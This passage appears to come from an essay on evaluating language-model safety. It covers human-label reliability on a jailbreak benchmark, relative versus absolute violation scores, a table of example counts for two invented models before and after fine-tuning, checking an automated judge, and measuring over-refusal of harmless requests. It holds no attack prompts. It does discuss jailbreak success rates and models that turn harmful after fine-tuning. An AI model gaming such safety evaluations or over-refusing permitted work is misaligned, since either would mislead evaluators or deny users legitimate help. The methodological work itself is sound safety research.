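Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. For the jailbreak benchmark, nine people graded the same 40 answers. Their reliability was 0.88 on whether an answer broke the rules, but only 0.63 on whether it gave real help and 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable. One person labelled the remaining 819 answers.

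### The case for relative scores

Relative grades have these faults, but absolute rates aren't always more informative. A 1% violation rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the prompts were, and a developer can lower it by choosing easier ones. Dividing it by a familiar system's rate on the same prompts gives the reader a point of comparison.

Ghosh and colleagues also want a grade that helps people without technical training decide whether to buy or release a system. Nobody has established what violation rate is acceptable, but a buyer can reasonably ask whether a system is as safe as the best small open models. As those reference models improve, the standard rises without a committee having to agree on a new threshold.

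Bai and colleagues got a wide range of harmful conversations by leaving the definition of harm open. Ranking two answers has a similar advantage over grading each one, because crowdworkers can often tell which answer is worse even when they couldn't say exactly where harm begins.

These are good reasons to use relative scores for choosing between products and collecting training data. But measuring what fine-tuning gained requires a fixed reference, such as the model's own starting checkpoint.

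### What to report instead

Developers could fix most of these faults by publishing four counts for each test. The table gives example counts for the invented models Plain and Curated on 1,000 harmful requests.

| Answers before and after fine-tuning | Plain | Curated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, then safe | 330 | 70 |
| Safe, then harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful both times | 70 | 30 |
| Safe both times | 590 | 890 |

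A reader can calculate almost everything else from these counts, including each model's attack success rate before and after fine-tuning. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% intervals for the final rates are about 6.5% to 9.8% for Plain and 3.0% to 5.4% for Curated, so Curated's lead is unlikely to be chance. The counts also separate ties between two safe answers from ties between two harmful ones, and they give the win rate under any rule for ties. Fine-tuning made 10 of each model's answers harmful, which can be seen in the counts but not in the overall rates.

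A developer who also wants to publish a relative grade should name the reference system and give its version, test date and raw violation count. Anyone can then recalculate the grade when the reference changes. MLCommons already requires developers to state the benchmark version and to mark results from retired versions as obsolete.

Developers should measure over-refusal separately by counting refusals of harmless requests for each group the requests mention. An average across groups would have hidden the gap between GPT-2's 92% and 20%. At least one set of harmful prompts should come from a source unrelated to both the curated pretraining text and the safety examples. If a model scores near zero before fine-tuning, the developer should add a harder test. Repeating the tests after benign fine-tuning would catch failures that appear only then.

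Checking the judge is the most expensive part. People need to grade a random sample of each model's answers, including those the judge passed as safe, so that the developer can report both of the judge's error rates for each model. If the judge flags 40 of Curated's 1,000 answers, reading those 40 will reveal the false alarms but not any harmful answers the judge missed, which are among the other 960.
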